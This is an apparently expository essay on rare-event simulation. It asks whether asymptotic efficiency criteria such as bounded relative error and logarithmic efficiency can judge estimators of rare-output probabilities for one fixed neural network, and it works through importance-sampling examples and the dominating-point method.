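# Whether asymptotic rare-event efficiency criteria apply to a fixed neural network

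## Rare outputs of one model and the definitions of estimator efficiency

Rare-event simulation is the part of computational statistics that estimates very small probabilities by random sampling. It is usually applied to queues, communication networks, machine reliability, insurance and finance, where a breakdown or a ruinous loss may have a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. An estimator (a random procedure whose output approximates the probability) can have a tiny absolute error and still be useless. If the true probability is $10^{-9}$, for example, an error of $10^{-6}$ is a thousand times too large to ignore. Specialists therefore judge estimators by their relative error, which is the standard deviation of the output divided by the true probability, and in particular by how the relative error changes as the event becomes rarer.

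Trained neural networks raise estimation problems of the same kind. An example is estimating the probability that a language model, given random text, answers with one particular, very unlikely word. The network, the word and the probability are all fixed, so nothing becomes "ever rarer", and it is unclear whether the field's standards of efficiency apply.

### The estimation problem

Wu and Hilton (2024) formally stated the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their motive was safety, since a model that behaves well on average can still do something very bad on rare inputs, and those inputs may no longer be rare in a different distribution of text, especially one that an adversary has chosen.

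A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input string $x$, the model $M$ assigns every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $M_i(x)$, called a logit. In Wu and Hilton's setting the model always outputs the token with the highest score. It never rolls dice, and all the chance in the problem comes from the input, which follows a stated distribution $D$. Pick one target token $t$. The true probability is

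$$q = \Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \Pr_{x \sim D}[M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t].$$

Equivalently, the event occurs when the margin is positive, where the margin is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

If the inputs have a fixed length, $q$ is a finite sum of the probabilities of every string that makes the model output $t$. There are too many strings to compute this sum in practice. The models Wu and Hilton used have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about $7 \times 10^{46}$ strings of just ten tokens. But $q$ is still a definite number, and sampling can estimate it without computing the sum.

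### Why counting fails

Naive sampling draws $n$ inputs from $D$, runs the model on each and reports the fraction that produced the target token. Each draw contributes a variable $Y$ that equals 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $q(1-q)$, and dividing by $q^2$ gives the relative variance of a single draw, $(1-q)/q$. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides that by $n$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)}{q^2} = \frac{1-q}{nq} \approx \frac{1}{nq}.$$

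For a relative error of 10%, the right-hand side must be $0.01$, so $n$ must be about $100/q$. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, calculates that $q = 10^{-6}$ requires $10^8$ samples. At $q = 10^{-9}$, the same accuracy requires about $10^{11}$.

With far fewer than $1/q$ samples, the count is almost always zero, which fits a probability of $10^{-10}$ about as well as it fits $10^{-20}$. Suppose the budget is $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ model calls, which Wu and Hilton allowed each method in their tests. If $q = 10^{-9}$, the chance of seeing the target token at least once is about 1 in 15,000. If it appears once, the estimate is $1/65{,}536$, which is about 15,000 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because the many zeros and occasional large overestimates average out to the true probability.

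Relative variance matters beyond naive sampling because it sets a sufficient sample size for any unbiased estimator. Write $V$ for the relative variance of one draw. Chebyshev's inequality states that

$$\Pr(|\hat q - q| > \delta q) \le \frac{V}{n\delta^2},$$

so $n = V/(\varepsilon\delta^2)$ draws are enough to land within a fraction $\delta$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Being within 10% with 95% confidence takes at most $2000V$ draws. (Often far fewer would do, since Chebyshev's inequality is loose.) Anyone who wants a smaller $n$ by this route has to find an estimator with a smaller $V$.

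### Importance sampling

The two main ways to estimate a small probability are splitting and importance sampling. Splitting writes the probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, those of reaching a first score level, then a second given the first, and so on. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the event is common, and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

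The correction takes one line of algebra. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the string $x$ under $D$ and $g(x)$ its probability under the proposal. Multiply and divide by $g$:

$$q = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t] = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t] = \mathbb E_{x\sim g}\big[L(x)\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $L(x) = p(x)/g(x)$ is the likelihood ratio. The estimator draws strings from $g$, gives each one that produces the target token the weight $L(x)$, gives the rest zero, and averages. It is unbiased for every proposal that meets one condition: $g(x)$ must be positive wherever $p(x)$ is positive and the model outputs $t$. A proposal that excludes some of the triggering strings misses their share of $q$ for good, however many samples one draws.

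Biondini gives an example small enough to check by hand, the probability of getting at least 85 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin. That probability is $2.4 \times 10^{-13}$, and none of Biondini's 100,000 simulated runs came close to 85 heads. If the simulation instead uses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, each head multiplies the run's weight by $0.5/0.7$ and each tail multiplies it by $0.5/0.3$, so a run with exactly 85 heads has a weight of about $8 \times 10^{-10}$. Such runs are still uncommon with the biased coin, but they do occur, and each adds a small, correctly weighted amount to the estimate. The same calculation works for random text with independent tokens, as long as the proposal also draws them independently, because the likelihood ratio is then a product with one factor per position.

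How much this helps depends on the second moment of a weighted draw $Y = L(x)\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]$. Under the proposal,

$$\mathbb E_g[Y^2] = \sum_x p(x)\,L(x)\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t], \qquad V = \frac{\mathbb E_g[Y^2]}{q^2} - 1.$$

$V$ is small when $L$ is small on the triggering strings, that is, when the proposal samples them much more often than $D$ does. The best choice is $g^*(x) = p(x)\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]/q$, which is $D$ restricted to the triggering strings. Every draw from it has weight exactly $q$, so a single draw gives the answer with zero variance. However, writing down $g^*$ requires already knowing $q$. Practical proposals approximate it, and how well they work depends on what the designer knows about which inputs cause the event. A proposal based on a bad guess can have far higher variance than naive sampling.

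### Families of problems and the two criteria

Everything above concerns a single probability. To compare methods in general, theorists replace the single event with a family of events $A_\gamma$, indexed by a rarity parameter $\gamma$, whose probabilities $q(\gamma) = \Pr(A_\gamma)$ tend to zero as $\gamma$ grows. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025), Choi and Glynn wrote that theoretical support for importance sampling "invariably" takes this form.

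In many applications, the parameter comes from the model. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, mention the buffer size or service times of a queue and the failure rates of components in a reliability model. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, say explicitly that they introduce the index "for modeling purpose", so that they can discuss rates.

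For each $\gamma$ there is an unbiased estimator $Y(\gamma)$ with standard deviation $\sigma(\gamma)$. It has *bounded relative error* if

$$\limsup_{\gamma\to\infty} \frac{\sigma(\gamma)}{q(\gamma)} < \infty.$$

This means that the relative error stays below a fixed constant beyond some value of $\gamma$, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy also stays bounded, however small $q$ becomes. If 10,000 samples are enough in the worst case, they are enough whether $q$ is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-60}$.

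Estimators that good are often hard to find. The weaker and more common criterion is *logarithmic efficiency*, which many authors call asymptotic efficiency or asymptotic optimality:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to\infty} \frac{\log \mathbb E[Y(\gamma)^2]}{\log q(\gamma)} = 2.$$

No unbiased estimator can have a second moment below $q^2$, so the limit of the ratio of logarithms cannot exceed 2. If the limit is 2, the second moment shrinks as fast as $q^2$, up to factors that are negligible on a logarithmic scale. For naive sampling, $\mathbb E[Y^2] = q$, so the ratio is exactly 1 at every $\gamma$.

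An equivalent condition is that the relative variance grows more slowly than $q^{-\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. *On the Efficient Simulation of the Left-Tail of the Sum* (2017) notes that the number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy is therefore $o(q^{-\varepsilon})$ for every positive $\varepsilon$ under logarithmic efficiency, compared with order $q^{-1}$ for naive sampling.

Bounded relative error implies logarithmic efficiency, but the converse is false. In the typical counterexample, given by L'Ecuyer and colleagues, $q$ falls exponentially in $\gamma$ while the relative variance grows polynomially. The relative error is then unbounded, but the estimator is still logarithmically efficient because the logarithm of the polynomial is negligible next to $\log q$. This holds for a polynomial of any degree, which is a weakness of the criterion. *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event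 Simulation* (Bai, Dieker and Lam, 2023) gives Gaussian problems in which the degree rises with the number of dimensions, so a logarithmically efficient estimator can still have an enormous relative error at values of $\gamma$ that people care about.

Stricter criteria also exist. Dey, Juneja and Agarwal (2018), in *Efficient simulation of density and probability of large deviations*, build estimators whose relative error goes to zero as the event gets rarer. L'Ecuyer and colleagues extend both standard criteria to higher moments, which affect whether the variance measured in a simulation is reliable.

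All of these definitions concern a tail of the family. The limit superior in the first definition does not constrain any initial stretch of $\gamma$. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider replacing it with a slightly stronger condition, a bound over the whole range of the parameter, but they treat the difference as a technicality that doesn't matter in typical applications. That seems fair for someone who has a whole family and is interested in its behavior as the event becomes rarer.

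### A normal tail, worked through

Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable, and suppose we want to estimate $q(\gamma) = \Pr(Z > \gamma)$. This is a good test because we know the value of every quantity without simulation. It is the one-dimensional case of an example that Bai, Dieker and Lam analyse.

Take as proposal a normal distribution with the same variance and its mean moved to the threshold, $N(\gamma, 1)$. Half the draws now exceed $\gamma$. The likelihood ratio is the standard normal density $\phi(z)$ divided by the shifted one:

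$$L(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{\phi(z-\gamma)} = e^{-\gamma z + \gamma^2/2}.$$

For the second moment, integrate $L(z)\phi(z)$ over $z > \gamma$. The exponent is $-z^2/2 - \gamma z + \gamma^2/2$, and completing the square turns it into $-(z+\gamma)^2/2 + \gamma^2$. What remains under the integral is a normal density centred at $-\gamma$, and the part of it above $\gamma$ has the same mass as a standard normal above $2\gamma$. Hence

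$$\mathbb E[Y^2] = e^{\gamma^2}\,\Pr(Z > 2\gamma).$$

For large $x$, $\Pr(Z > x)$ is close to $e^{-x^2/2}/(x\sqrt{2\pi})$. Applying this to both $\Pr(Z > 2\gamma)$ and $q$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E[Y^2]}{q^2} \approx \frac{e^{-\gamma^2}/(2\gamma\sqrt{2\pi})}{e^{-\gamma^2}/(2\pi\gamma^2)} = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{2}\,\gamma \approx 1.25\,\gamma.$$

The ratio grows without limit, so the estimator does not have bounded relative error. It grows only linearly in $\gamma$, though, while $q$ falls like $e^{-\gamma^2/2}$, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient. Exact values show how little the failure of the stronger criterion costs here:

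| $\gamma$ | $q$ | Relative variance, naive | Relative variance, proposal $N(\gamma,1)$ | Draws for 10% error, naive | Draws for 10% error, proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | 740 | 3.4 | 74,000 | 340 |
| 5 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $3.5\times10^{6}$ | 5.7 | $3.5\times10^{8}$ | 570 |
| 6 | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | $1.0\times10^{9}$ | 6.9 | $1.0\times10^{11}$ | 690 |
| 10 | $7.6\times10^{-24}$ | $1.3\times10^{23}$ | 11.7 | $1.3\times10^{25}$ | 1,200 |

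At $\gamma = 6$ the probability is about $10^{-9}$, and 690 draws suffice where naive sampling needs $10^{11}$. At $\gamma = 10$ the event is more than a hundred trillion times rarer but requires less than twice as many draws.

The logarithmic ratio is a poor guide to how many samples an estimate needs. It rises from about 1.87 at $\gamma = 5$ to about 1.95 at $\gamma = 10$, closer to its ideal value of 2, even though the estimator gets slightly worse. Because the ratio tracks a rate of growth, the number of samples needed at a particular $\gamma$ has to be worked out from the relative variance.

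With more knowledge, one can do better than the shifted normal. Nagaraj, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas*, replace it with a shifted and scaled exponential distribution and obtain bounded relative error. In one dimension, a proposal that starts at $\gamma$ and decays at rate $\gamma$ puts every draw in the event and falls off almost exactly as the normal density does just above the threshold. A direct calculation at $\gamma = 5$ gives a relative variance of about 0.005, so one draw is typically within about 7% of the true value.

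To achieve that improvement, the general version needs the most likely point of the event, the shape of the event's boundary around that point, and a flat surface that touches the boundary there and has the whole event on one side. Nagaraj and colleagues remark that finding the most likely point could be challenging when the only access to the event is an oracle that reports whether a given point belongs to it. A trained network with a target token $t$ is close to that situation, since one can run it on an input and see whether $t$ comes out. One can also compute gradients of the logits, which helps, but the model comes with no formula for the set of strings that trigger $t$.

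### Two limits that go by the name "asymptotic"

Half of the confusion about whether asymptotic theory applies to a fixed network comes from the word. It can refer to two different limits.

In one of them the problem stays the same and the computing budget grows. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, start from decision theory and define an estimator's efficiency at a given budget as the reciprocal of its overall expected cost, which includes both producing the estimate and acting on it. They concede that one can rarely calculate this for a particular budget. But as the budget goes to infinity, the definition leads to the rule Hammersley and Handscomb proposed in 1964, that efficiency is inversely proportional to the product of the variance and the labour per estimate.

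The rule is easy to apply to importance sampling. If one draw has relative variance $V$ and costs $c$, a budget $B$ buys $B/c$ draws, and the squared relative error of their average is

$$\frac{Vc}{B}.$$

The estimator with the smaller product $Vc$ is more efficient. Suppose that in the normal example at $\gamma = 5$, each draw from the proposal took a thousand times as much computation as a naive one. The product would be about 5,700 for importance sampling and 3.5 million for naive sampling, so importance sampling would still be more efficient by a factor of about 600.

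The rule concerns a single problem in which $M$, $D$ and $t$ stay fixed and only $B$ varies, so it holds for a trained network as it does for a queue. If anything, the conditions are easier to meet for a network, because inputs of fixed length form a finite set. Every proposal that covers the triggering strings therefore has a finite variance, and the central limit theorem applies to the average. But the rule does not guarantee that a realistic budget is anywhere near the limit. For naive sampling at $q = 10^{-9}$ with 65,536 calls, the formula gives a relative error of about 124. That is correct as a standard deviation, but it is a poor description of what a user sees, because nearly every run returns zero.

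The other limit holds the accuracy target fixed, or sometimes the budget, and sends $q$ itself to zero along a family. Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency belong here. L'Ecuyer and colleagues spell out what it means for naive sampling: with a fixed number of samples the relative error grows without bound, and keeping it bounded requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as $1/q$. They also point out that the standard definitions ignore computing time, which may itself rise as the event becomes rarer. Some authors therefore multiply the variance by the expected cost of a draw in these criteria too. The resulting formula looks like Glynn and Whitt's, but the limit is still one of rarity. (The two can also move together. Choi and Glynn let the sample size grow as a power of $1/q$ in order to study samplers that have not yet converged.)

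The rarity limit is attractive because it justifies extrapolation. Someone who has proved bounded relative error for a family of events can use the same sample size even for events far too rare to check by counting, and we would like to do this for a dangerous output of a language model. The normal example comes with a family because $\gamma$ is part of the event, so changing it from 5 to 6 gives the next problem. When $M$, $D$ and $t$ are all fixed, the problem statement contains no such number to change.

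## The view that one model and one token give the criteria nothing to apply to

On this view, neither bounded relative error nor logarithmic efficiency can separate a good estimator from a bad one for a single model and token, because both are defined only for sequences of problems. None of the authors cited below argues this about language models. The argument is reconstructed from the definitions and from what rare-event specialists write about their practice.

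### The constant sequence

Nakayama and Tuffin (2023), in *Efficiency of Estimating Functions of Means in Rare-Event Contexts*, define relative error for a single problem with a nonzero answer. They introduce a rarity parameter, and with it a sequence of models, only for the efficiency criteria. Applying those criteria to a fixed $M$, $D$ and $t$ would require a constant sequence, with $q(\gamma) = q$ for every $\gamma$.

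With one model and one token, bounded relative error requires only that $\sigma/q$ be finite, so every estimator with finite variance passes. Naive sampling at $q = 10^{-9}$ passes even though it has a relative error of about 31,600 per draw and needs $10^{11}$ draws for 10% accuracy, because both numbers are constants and therefore trivially bounded.

For a fixed model and token, logarithmic efficiency rejects every estimator with nonzero variance. The ratio $\log \mathbb E[Y^2]/\log q$ is a fixed number, and it equals 2 only if $\mathbb E[Y^2] = q^2$, which means zero variance. The shifted normal proposal at $\gamma = 5$ fails with a ratio of 1.87, although it needs only 570 draws, and naive sampling fails with a ratio of 1. Bounded relative error also no longer implies logarithmic efficiency, because the proof needs $\log q$ to go to minus infinity. Bounded relative error accepts every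 estimator with finite variance, so neither criterion can rank two estimators with finite, nonzero variance.

Specialists exclude this case. In *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks*, Fuh, Jia and Kou (2023) remark that logarithmic efficiency makes sense only when the probability tends to zero. Nakayama and Tuffin decline to define it for a quantity that tends to a nonzero constant because no appropriate definition is obvious.

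Taking many target tokens instead of one doesn't help, because a vocabulary is finite and the largest of finitely many finite relative errors is still finite. Inputs of a fixed length also form a finite set, so with $D$ fixed, the probability of any event on those inputs can take only finitely many values. No sequence of such events can therefore have positive probabilities that tend to zero. A limit requires changing the input distribution or letting the inputs grow longer.

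### One problem on two families

Someone who accepts this could propose a family of problems that includes the one of interest. But many families include it, and whether an estimator is efficient can depend on which one they choose.

Let $Z$ be standard normal, and let the event be $\{Z > 5 \text{ or } Z < -5.5\}$. Its probability is $3.06 \times 10^{-7}$, of which the left-hand region contributes about 6%. Use the proposal $N(\gamma, 1)$ with $\gamma = 5$, which aims at the right-hand region and ignores the other. For a general left-hand threshold $-b$, the same completing of the square as in the one-sided example gives

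$$\mathbb E[Y^2] = e^{\gamma^2}\Pr(Z > 2\gamma) + e^{\gamma^2}\Pr(Z < \gamma - b).$$

The second term is the trouble. A draw from $N(5,1)$ almost never lands below $-5.5$, but one that did would have a weight of at least $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, in an estimate of a number near $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The relative variance comes to $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, compared with $3.3 \times 10^6$ for naive sampling. (An ordinary run would never draw such a point, and would simply return an estimate about 6% too low.)

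The problem can be embedded in the family $\{Z > \gamma \text{ or } Z < -1.1\gamma\}$, with $N(\gamma,1)$ as the sampling distribution throughout. Then $b = 1.1\gamma$, so the second term is $e^{\gamma^2}\Pr(Z < -0.1\gamma)$, which grows like $e^{0.995\gamma^2}$. Since $q$ falls like $e^{-\gamma^2/2}$, the logarithmic ratio tends to $-1.99$. Logarithmic efficiency requires a limit of 2, and even naive sampling has a limit of 1.

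The family $\{Z > \gamma \text{ or } Z < -(10\gamma - 44.5)\}$ also has a left-hand threshold of $-5.5$ at $\gamma = 5$, so the problem and the proposal there are the same as before. But the second term is now $e^{\gamma^2}\Pr(Z < -(9\gamma - 44.5))$, which falls like $e^{-39.5\gamma^2}$ to leading order and soon becomes negligible compared with the first. The ratio therefore tends to 2, and the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

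| $\gamma$ | Relative variance, left threshold $-1.1\gamma$ | Relative variance, left threshold $-(10\gamma-44.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.4\times10^{23}$ | $2.4\times10^{23}$ |
| 6 | $1.2\times10^{33}$ | $4.6\times10^{12}$ |
| 7 | $2.8\times10^{44}$ | 8.1 |
| 10 | $7.3\times10^{88}$ | 11.7 |

The two results differ only for problems further down the columns. In the row for the problem someone wants to solve, the estimator has the same enormous variance in both families.

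The second family is contrived. A more natural choice moves both thresholds in proportion, as Bai and colleagues do in a textbook-style example whose left-hand threshold is always twice as far out as the right-hand one. The estimator fails there too, but the result depends on the ratio. With a left-hand threshold of $-k\gamma$, the formula above gives logarithmic efficiency when $k$ is at least 3 and inefficiency when it is less. Only the family with $k = 1.1$ includes the original problem, so a rule of proportionality settles the matter here, but only because someone has chosen that rule.

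The same ambiguity arises in ordinary applications. The sum of $n = 100$ independent standard normal variables exceeds 30 with probability about $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$. That threshold can be read as $0.3n$ or as $3\sqrt n$. At $n = 400$, the first reading gives a threshold of 120 and a probability of about $10^{-9}$, while the second gives a threshold of 60 and the same probability as before. Fuh and colleagues use the second kind of limit because they think it suits the moderately small probabilities of finance and epidemiology. The probability then tends to a positive number, so the usual criterion doesn't apply. They therefore add a second index that pushes the threshold outward more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and redefine logarithmic efficiency along the combined limit. They cite Asmussen and Glynn's textbook, which calls a limiting regime a "mathematical formalism" because rarity can arise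 in more than one way.

### Constants and slowly growing factors

Even with an agreed family, we might learn little from its limit about the probability of interest. If the left-hand threshold is instead $-(3\gamma - 9.5)$, which is again $-5.5$ at $\gamma = 5$, the relative variance grows roughly like $e^{19\gamma}$. That is still negligible on a logarithmic scale next to $e^{\gamma^2/2}$, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient. But at $\gamma = 10$ its relative variance is $2 \times 10^{64}$, against $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ for naive sampling, and it doesn't outperform naive sampling until the probability falls to about $10^{-274}$.

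I built that example to be bad, but published estimators show the same pattern. Botev, Salomone and Mackinlay (2017), in *Accurate Computation of the Distribution of Sums of Dependent Log-Normals*, estimated the chance that a sum of 30 independent log-normal variables exceeds a threshold, using ten million runs per method. When the probability was about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, an estimator due to Asmussen and Kroese gave $8 \times 10^{-20}$, which is too low by a factor of about 5,000. Its reported relative error was 64%, far too small to account for the gap. Below about $10^{-43}$, it agreed with their own estimator to within about 1%, and its error kept shrinking as the event became rarer. Testing it only on those extremely rare events would have missed its large error on the more common one.

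They found a related problem in an estimator whose relative error provably vanishes in the limit, a stronger property than bounded relative error. The method splits the event into two parts, one where a single term of the sum exceeds the threshold by itself and one where the terms exceed it only together. It estimates the first part very accurately and the second badly. This does no harm in the limit, where the first part accounts for nearly all of the probability. But in an example with positively correlated terms, the true probability at one threshold was $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$, while the formula for the first part gave $2.2 \times 10^{-32}$. That formula became a useful approximation to the whole probability only when the probability was below about $10^{-233}$.

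Dupuis, Spiliopoulos and Zhou (2013), in *Escaping from an attractor*, explain a failure of this kind. The rare event they study is random noise pushing a system away from a stable resting point and out of a region before a deadline. The rarity parameter is the noise strength, which tends to zero. Some importance sampling schemes have a second moment that falls at nearly the best possible exponential rate, but with a large factor in front. Because of this factor, the schemes do little better than ordinary Monte Carlo when the noise is "small but not too small". Dupuis et al. therefore avoid the phrase "asymptotic optimality" and discuss the rate and the factor separately. *Importance sampling for metastable and multiscale dynamical systems* (2017) states that, for such systems, asymptotic optimality is necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

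The gap also matters at probabilities that naive sampling can check. Fuh and colleagues estimated a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for a large rise in a stock price with random volatility. A method derived from large-deviations theory, the usual route to logarithmic efficiency, cut the standard deviation by a factor of 3.5 relative to naive sampling. Their own method, which minimises the variance directly, cut it by a factor of 60, so its variance was about 300 times smaller than that of the large-deviations method.

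However, *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) states that there is no substantial practical difference between bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency. This was right in the one-sided normal example, where the weaker property introduced a factor of about $1.25\gamma$. Botev and colleagues report a similar case for a left-tail probability near $10^{-71}$. Their logarithmically efficient estimator had an error of only 0.003%, although the error of their strongly efficient estimator was thousands of times smaller. So the hidden factors are often harmless, but we cannot tell from the limit alone whether they are harmless in a given case. We have to calculate them or run the estimator.

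### The reply that every real system is fixed

If this argument worked against language models, it would seem to work against other fixed systems too. A particular network switch has a fixed buffer size, and a particular power station has pumps with fixed failure rates. Each has one probability of failure, yet engineers have applied asymptotic criteria to such systems for decades. L'Ecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst does this by defining some of the model's parameters as functions of the rarity parameter "in a convenient way".

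Nakayama and Tuffin describe the standard sequence of models for highly reliable machines. Component failure rates shrink as powers of $1/r$, where $r$ is their rarity parameter, while repair rates and the combinations of failed components that bring the system down stay the same. The actual machine is not assumed to go through this sequence.

The reply defeats the simplest form of the objection. Being a single fixed system can't by itself disqualify a trained network, or it would disqualify the switch and the power station as well. The fiction is also useful, because a theorem about a family at least covers systems that nobody has simulated. Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin (2005), in *New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation*, recall that some early papers compared methods only on test sets, and complain that it is difficult to extrapolate from these to other systems or to learn how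 to design better methods.

The reply still leaves the problem of choosing the family, because real machines have that problem too. Cancela and colleagues consider a communication network whose links fail independently. They write the reliability of link $i$ as $1 - a_i\varepsilon^{b_i}$, so the event becomes rarer as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. For a given network, many choices of $a_i$ and $b_i$ produce the same reliabilities, and a small example shows that the choice can matter.

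Suppose two routes connect sites $s$ and $t$, one through $u$ and one through $v$, and another link joins $u$ to $v$. Links $s$–$u$, $v$–$t$ and $u$–$v$ each fail with probability 0.01, and links $u$–$t$ and $s$–$v$ each fail with probability 0.0001. The probability that $s$ and $t$ are disconnected is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The method that Cancela and colleagues analyse is a faster version of naive sampling. It calculates how many random copies of the network to skip because at least one of the two direct routes is intact, and simulates only the copies in which both are broken. The sites are disconnected in about 3% of those copies. Reaching a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 3,400 simulated copies, compared with 33 million for naive sampling.

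Their criterion for this method, bounded relative efficiency, requires the computing time for a given relative error to stay bounded. For the two-route example:

- Read 0.01 as $\varepsilon$ and 0.0001 as $\varepsilon^2$. The chance that both routes break is then of order $\varepsilon^2$, while the chance of losing contact is of order $\varepsilon^3$. The useful share of the simulated copies shrinks to zero, and the method fails.
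- Read 0.01 as $\varepsilon$ and 0.0001 as $0.01\varepsilon$. Both chances are now of order $\varepsilon^2$, the useful share settles at about 2%, and the method passes.

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ both readings describe the same five links, and the method needs the same 3,400 copies.

Queueing theorists and reliability engineers have a better basis for choosing a family. A buffer size appears explicitly in the equations of a queue, and an operator could install a larger buffer. An engineer may know that two kinds of component differ because one has a backup, which is a reason to write its failure probability as $\varepsilon^2$ rather than as a small multiple of $\varepsilon$. The equations also specify the next system in the family and often show how its rare event comes about. Dupuis and colleagues note, for example, that the trouble with resting points doesn't arise in the corresponding problem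 for stochastic networks. They relate this to a network without noise emptying in finite time, whereas their system takes infinitely long to settle. One can know this kind of thing only about a family whose equations one can write down.

The estimator must also be defined for every member of the family. In the normal example, the rule $N(\gamma,1)$ gives a proposal for every $\gamma$, which made it possible to calculate the second moment for all $\gamma$ at once. In a queue or a reliability model, the analyst can likewise define the proposal in terms of the arrival, service or failure rates.

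A trained network has no comparable formula. Its weights come from training, and no known equation gives the strings that trigger token $t$ as a function of model size or some other number. A larger model trained on the same text is a different function, and its triggering strings may have nothing in common with those of the first. An estimator that searches for good proposals can run on both models, but bounding its variance across the sequence of models would require knowing what the search will find in each one.

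This gap in what we know about trained networks doesn't prove that no useful family exists. Bai and colleagues supplied one for a small image classifier by shrinking the random noise added to a single picture, which leaves the network unchanged. Raising a threshold on a language model's output score would also leave the network unchanged. But if the input distribution and input length are fixed, the probability drops to exactly zero at some finite threshold, so this gives a range of increasingly rare events but no true limit. Anyone who proposes such a parameter has to justify choosing it over the alternatives and then control the estimator's variance as the parameter changes. Even then, the theorem would describe how the variance grows, but the error at the one probability of interest would still depend on the constants.

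## The view that an output threshold supplies the rarity parameter

A network with a real-valued output has an obvious candidate for the missing number. If $g$ is the trained network and $g(X)$ its output on a random input $X$, the event $g(X) \ge \gamma$ becomes rarer as $\gamma$ rises, while the network and the input distribution stay the same. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, work with exactly this family. They draw $X$ from a Gaussian distribution and study

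$$q(\gamma) = \Pr(g(X) \ge \gamma) \quad\text{as } \gamma \to \infty.$$

They prove that their estimator is logarithmically efficient, so the standard criteria can apply to one trained network, at least under their conditions. One condition is that $g$ is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions and $g$ is linear on each. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero, have this property.

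### Dominating points

In the one-dimensional normal example, the proposal was centred on the threshold, which is the most likely point of the event. Centring a Gaussian on the most likely point also works in many dimensions if the event is convex. But the set of inputs on which a network's output exceeds $\gamma$ may consist of several separate regions, and a proposal aimed at only one of them can fail badly, as in the two-sided example.

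To prevent this, Bai and colleagues use a set of centres, called dominating points. Suppose we shift and rescale the inputs so that $X$ is standard normal. The most likely point of any set is then the one nearest the origin. Each centre $a$ defines a half-space, $\{x : a\cdot(x-a) \ge 0\}$, which is everything beyond the flat surface through $a$ at right angles to the line from the origin to $a$. The centres are dominating points if their half-spaces together cover the event, if each centre is the nearest point to the origin in its own part of the event, and if none can be dropped.

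The search is sequential:

1. Find the point of the event nearest the origin.
2. Remove everything in that point's half-space from the search.
3. Find the nearest point in what remains, and repeat until nothing remains.

The search ends because $g$ has finitely many linear pieces and each step eliminates at least one. The event is convex within each piece, so when the nearest remaining point lies in a piece, its half-space covers whatever remains of the event in that piece.

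Finding the nearest point is an optimisation problem with the network as a constraint, and Bai and colleagues write it as a mixed integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Take a single ReLU with input $v$ and output $y$, and suppose that $v$ always lies between a negative number $b$ and a positive number $h$. The constraints

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge v,\qquad y \le hz,\qquad y \le v - b(1-z),\qquad z \in \{0,1\}$$

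force $y = v$ when $z = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $z = 0$, which is what the unit does. The program needs one such variable per ReLU, so its size grows only linearly with the network. Its solution time can grow much faster.

Given dominating points $a_1, \dots, a_r$, the proposal picks one at random with equal probability and draws from a Gaussian centred on it. For the two-sided event $\{Z > 5 \text{ or } Z < -5.5\}$ the dominating points are $5$ and $-5.5$. An equal mixture of $N(5,1)$ and $N(-5.5,1)$ has a relative variance of about 11, so 1,100 draws give 10% accuracy. (In their 2021 paper on efficiency criteria, Bai and colleagues ask whether one really needs all the dominating points.)

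### The efficiency theorem

The proof bounds the likelihood ratio. Let $a_1$ be the dominating point nearest the origin. For a point $x$ in the part of the event assigned to $a_i$, the mixture density is at least $1/r$ times the density centred on $a_i$, so

$$L(x) \le r\,e^{-\|a_i\|^2/2 \,-\, a_i\cdot(x-a_i)} \le r\,e^{-\|a_1\|^2/2}.$$

The second inequality holds because $x$ lies in the half-space of $a_i$, which makes $a_i\cdot(x-a_i)$ non-negative, and because $a_i$ is no nearer the origin than $a_1$. Averaging over the event gives

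$$\frac{\mathbb E[Y^2]}{q^2} \le \frac{r\,e^{-\|a_1\|^2/2}}{q}.$$

The remaining step, which takes up most of the paper's proof, is to show that $q(\gamma)$ falls like $e^{-\|a_1\|^2/2}$ up to a factor polynomial in $\gamma$. The right-hand side then grows at most polynomially while $q$ falls exponentially or faster, which is enough for logarithmic efficiency. For the one-sided normal tail, the bound is about $2.5\gamma$, twice the true value.

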